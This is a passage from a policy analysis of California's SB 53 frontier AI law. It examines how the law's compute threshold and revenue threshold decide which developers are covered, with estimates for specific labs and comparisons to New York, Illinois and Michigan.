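Their letter overstated the problem by saying the bill covered models above 10^26 operations "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Under the new text, smaller developers also had duties, though lighter ones. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

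At the committee's hearing on 11 September, Wiener said of the amendments that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, and brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. Neither said who had proposed the $500 million figure.

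Billen's claim is doubtful with regard to the thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo, rather than the report, had suggested lighter duties for smaller companies, and nothing in the hearing connects them to the amendment. The September version also weakened the updating that the report had asked for, because it kept a review of the thresholds but no longer let anyone outside the legislature act on the results.

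When the Office of Senate Floor Analyses analyzed the September text, it reprinted Wiener's earlier statement that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope "as recommended by the Report", although the bill no longer included that power.

The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, pointed out that malicious developers might have less than $500 million in revenue and so stay "under the radar". Wiener defended the revenue threshold as a matter of fairness, replying that he didn't want to give startups the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI" because startups might not have the same resources. His argument about what companies can afford is reasonable, but it mostly doesn't address Dixon's concern about danger.

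Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave a weaker justification. In a letter that the committee printed, it argued that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". That may be true of small companies in general, but the revenue threshold only affects companies that have already trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The two tiers softened the effect of the revenue threshold by extending the law to smaller companies and reducing the burden on medium-sized ones. Under the July amendments, a developer above 10^26 operations with $80 million in revenue would have had none of a large developer's duties. The September amendment gave it some basic ones. It also moved a developer with $300 million in revenue from the full set of duties to the basic set.

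### What the final law requires

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. His office said the law built on the report. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in a joint statement that the law moved California toward the report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify".

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a common owner with it. A company with high revenue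 therefore can't avoid the large-developer category by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue.

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees in safety roles who report serious dangers.

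Most of the law's obligations apply only to large frontier developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in their transparency reports. They send confidential summaries for models they use internally to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

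The tiers also differ in enforcement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. A smaller frontier developer has to publish its short report and disclose incidents, but doesn't face that penalty for failing to.

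The three factors borrowed from the report stayed in the bill when the task moved to the Department of Technology. When the department recommends new definitions, it must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The committee expected that the department could also recommend criteria based on capabilities. The yearly review might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Assembly's floor analysis. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt any of them.

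## Whom do SB 53's two lines cover and miss, judged by the report's own tests?

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue condition therefore only narrows the group of companies that meet the compute condition. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model of its own has no duties under SB 53.

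That answers one of the Working Group's two objections to developer-level thresholds, that they cover large companies that are only trying out AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the legislature's final votes, cites about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million and warns that the bill could apply to thousands of them. But it adds that such companies will almost certainly license a model from someone else because building one is so expensive.

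The other objection still stands, because the revenue condition exempts the small companies with influential and risky models that worried Bommasani and colleagues. They thought compute might work as an initial filter, with closer scrutiny of whatever it caught. After compute, SB 53 checks the company's revenue, which measures what the company can afford rather than what its model can do. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations and $400 million in revenue doesn't have to assess the model for catastrophic risk, so perhaps nobody will run the tests that could show whether exempting it was safe.

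The gap is widest when a company uses its model only internally. Under SB 53 as enacted, a smaller frontier developer publishes its short transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and only large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. A small lab that used a frontier model only in-house would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish anything about the model.

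### Which developers fall where

It is hard to tell which companies exceed the compute threshold because many developers don't publish their training compute. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major labs to cross the threshold soon. (Singer was a lead writer of the California report.) Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* instead states that no existing model met the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

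Brookings is almost certainly wrong about this. In June 2024, the Assembly's privacy committee put the leading models at about a tenth of the threshold, or one order of magnitude below it. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler give, they would now use about 3 × 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a projection that around 30 models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

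The table below sorts some developers on this evidence. Italics mark placements that are inferences or that depend on unpublished figures.

| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^26 operations** | OpenAI, xAI, *Anthropic, Google, probably Meta, possibly Microsoft* | *No confirmed case; Safe Superintelligence is a candidate* |
| **10^26 operations or fewer** | Airbnb, *possibly Alibaba* | *DeepSeek, possibly Moonshot* |

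The top left cell holds the companies the legislature had in mind, and Brookings lists most of them among the five to eight it considers covered. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and later became part of the rocket company SpaceX. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, xAI's place in the heavier tier doesn't depend on how many people pay for its chatbot.

The top right cell matters most for the Working Group's objection. It has no confirmed example, but a well-funded lab with little to sell could easily fall into it. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, so $3 billion would pay for more than 40 of them. The company doesn't publish its training compute,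 so it may or may not have crossed the threshold.

A growing company can also be in this cell temporarily. Because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a startup that earned $300 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 stays in the lighter tier until January 2027. That delay matters more in AI than in most industries because developers can release several generations of a model in that time.

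### DeepSeek, the report's own example

The Working Group's example of a small organization with a risky model was DeepSeek. The company's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives the figures needed to estimate its training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

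6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

which is about a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Even if a regulator wrongly counted all 671 billion parameters, the total would be only about 6 × 10^25. DeepSeek's better-known R1 model is V3's base model with further training, mainly reinforcement learning. To push R1 over the threshold, that extra training would have had to use some 29 times as much compute as the original run.

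Yet Bommasani and colleagues list R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. So does the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which also explains the bill's 10^26 definition. Meta's Llama 3.3, another model on the Working Group's list, had 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 therefore defines "frontier" more narrowly than the report that inspired it.

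Dropping the revenue condition would not have brought DeepSeek under SB 53, because its models fall below the compute threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies cited DeepSeek, quoting the Working Group, when they argued against that condition. The example is better evidence against relying on training compute alone, which the Working Group also opposed.

DeepSeek's latest models would still fall below the threshold, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025. With V3's design, DeepSeek would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It would more likely reach that level with a model that uses many more parameters per token. Other makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were in a similar position. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion training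 tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot has since released larger models, so its place in the table is uncertain.

How much this gap matters depends on what such models can do. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results are evidence of weak safeguards, which are dangerous only if the model has dangerous abilities. SB 53 doesn't require a developer below the threshold to find out whether its model has them.

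### Compute under the three tests

Training compute does better on timing than on the Working Group's other two practical tests, measurability and outside verification. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so a company can tell from its planned compute that the law will apply.

The timing is less clear when training continues after release, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. If a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds an unplanned 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold after the public already has an earlier version. Counting this work is still sensible, because otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by shifting compute into later stages.

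Compute is harder to measure when one company modifies another's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, interprets the law as counting the original developer's compute toward the modifier's total. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer under this interpretation, and its revenue would put it in the tier with heavier obligations. Airbnb might not know that it had become one, because Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute it had used.

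*More on SB 53* takes the opposite view, that a company can customize someone else's model without acquiring any duties. SB 53's text supports this view, at least for Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb would have used only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

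But under the narrower reading, a frontier model could have no frontier developer. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has passed the 10^26 threshold by itself. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build near-frontier products on open-weight models with little oversight. The Working Group had called rules for modified models "essential for ensuring proportionality", and SB 53 handles them only partly.

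Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer could train a large teacher model, distill it into a smaller one below the threshold, and release the smaller one without a transparency report, because that duty applies only to frontier models. Curl overstates the loophole in warning that the developer could escape the law, since training the teacher would already make it a frontier developer, whether or not it released the teacher. But a company that distilled someone else's model might have no duties at all. Curl suggests counting the teacher's compute too, but admits that this would be hard to trace.

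Outside verification is the weakest point, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report training compute to the state. Brookings disagreed with Singer and Phillips-Robins about whether any model had crossed the threshold, which suggests that outsiders can't easily tell.

### Revenue under the three tests

Revenue is easier to measure than compute. Accountants have settled methods for it, and companies already calculate it for tax. Using the whole company's revenue also means officials don't have to decide how much of Google's advertising income depends on AI. But officials can't tell much about a company's AI business from its total revenue. A retailer and a specialist AI lab with the same revenue are treated the same if each trains a frontier model, although one may have a safety team and the other only a handful of engineers.

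The affiliate rule complicates the revenue calculation for some private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and the same founder controls both. If DeepSeek crossed the compute threshold, the fund's revenue would count toward the $500 million revenue threshold.

Revenue does reasonably well on timing. A company that starts training in October knows its revenue for the previous year. But if it releases the model the following March, its duties depend on its revenue for the year that was still under way when training began. A fast-growing company may therefore have to guess which tier it will be in.

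Outsiders can look up the revenue of a publicly traded company, but many AI developers are private, and SB 53 doesn't make them file their accounts with the state. To outsiders, a private developer that wrongly placed itself in the lighter tier would look much like one that belonged there. This is the "null compliance" problem that the Working Group drew from New York City's hiring law, but it is milder here because the Attorney General could determine the right tier by obtaining the company's accounts.

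Revenue therefore passes the practical tests about as well as compute does, and does better on measurement. It is weak on the Working Group's main rule, that a threshold should fit the law's aim.

### Is the revenue condition justified?

*More on SB 53* gives the clearest version of the case against exempting low-revenue developers. If the legislature is worried about a model's capabilities, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean startup trains it. The post doesn't call for wider regulation, and holds that the bill's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. It objects, correctly, that the exemption contradicts the bill's own reasoning.

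A revenue threshold may be defensible for harms that grow with the number of users, because a company that earns little probably has few customers. But SB 53 is about catastrophes, and one group that gets help with a biological weapon is enough to cause one. Revenue also doesn't show how widely an open-weight model is used, because millions of people can use it without paying the developer anything.

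Protecting startups is a better defense of the revenue threshold. The Working Group says that such a threshold may be appropriate when a law aims to encourage startups, and *More on SB 53* accepts that there is a practical case. Requiring every newcomer to pay for a compliance program could shield the largest companies from competition.

The legislature's findings support this aim only in part. They refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the compute threshold already exempts those companies. The revenue condition adds relief for smaller companies at the frontier, and any company that can spend $70 million on one training run can probably afford to write a safety framework. This argument will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same run would cost less than $20 million by 2028, and the threshold could start to cover startups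 for whom the paperwork is a real burden.

In SB 53's findings, the Legislature also concedes that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may require new legislation. *More on SB 53* reads this as almost admitting that the exemption for smaller companies is provisional, and advises companies not to count on it.

Critics also object to thresholds in general. According to *More on SB 53*, economists generally dislike rules that impose different costs on companies doing the same thing, because such rules distort competition. Companies may stop growing just short of a threshold, as some French firms do at 50 employees, or large companies may hire small, exempt ones to do the regulated work. Brookings reports a similar worry about a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53: developers might train their models with just under 10^26 operations or arrange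 their business to stay below $500 million in revenue.

The heavier duties that begin at $500 million in revenue probably give companies little reason to stay below that line. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of that revenue, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. The affiliate rule blocks the simplest restructuring but not outsourcing. A large company could pay an independent lab to train a model, and if the lab's revenue stayed below $500 million, nobody would have to meet the heavier duties for that model.

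A developer that uses less training compute to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model, as Heim and Koessler argued. A company has the most reason to do this if it can make up the difference with better algorithms or more inference compute, and its model may then be just as dangerous as one above the threshold.

Curl proposes a different company test, which would count all the compute that went into a model but limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. It would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This test fits the Working Group's advice better than total revenue does, because it is based on the AI business itself. But someone would have to decide what counts as substantial, so it would be harder to measure than total revenue.

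### New York, Illinois and the first review

New York has adopted both of California's thresholds. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, selected developers by total compute spending, with a threshold of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the agreed version uses 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements with a new state office, which should make it easier to see which developers consider themselves covered.

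A lab with $3 billion from investors and no sales could have met New York's original spending test, but it doesn't meet the revenue test that replaced it. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover that lab if it spent enough. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. The foundation would rather have states share one definition, so that developers don't face different rules in each, and it suggests SB 53 as a possible model. A shared definition saves companies money, but if its threshold is badly placed, it is wrong in several states and each legislature has to correct it.

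Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a measure based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Singer as lead writer, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53. Illinois also uses the term "large frontier developer". The shared term suggests that the thresholds are the same, but Illinois could have set its own numbers.

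California is reviewing its thresholds. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on all three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) until the end of May 2026. The state's register of reports owed to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, but it is not due until 1 January 2027.

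The department has to recommend definitions that limit "frontier model" to models at the frontier of AI development. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a response to scope creep, as more models cross a fixed threshold. That suggests raising the 10^26 threshold, which would leave models like DeepSeek's even further from being covered.

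The department's task is to find a definition of large frontier developers that "applies to well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a poor measure of resources, because a lab with billions of dollars in the bank is well resourced even without customers. The department could therefore recommend adding a test of spending or capital without departing from the law's purpose.

Newsom's administration has meanwhile proposed going much further, with state safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 18 November 2026). These recommendations are separate from the department's review, and the legislature would have to decide whether "all" includes companies below either threshold.
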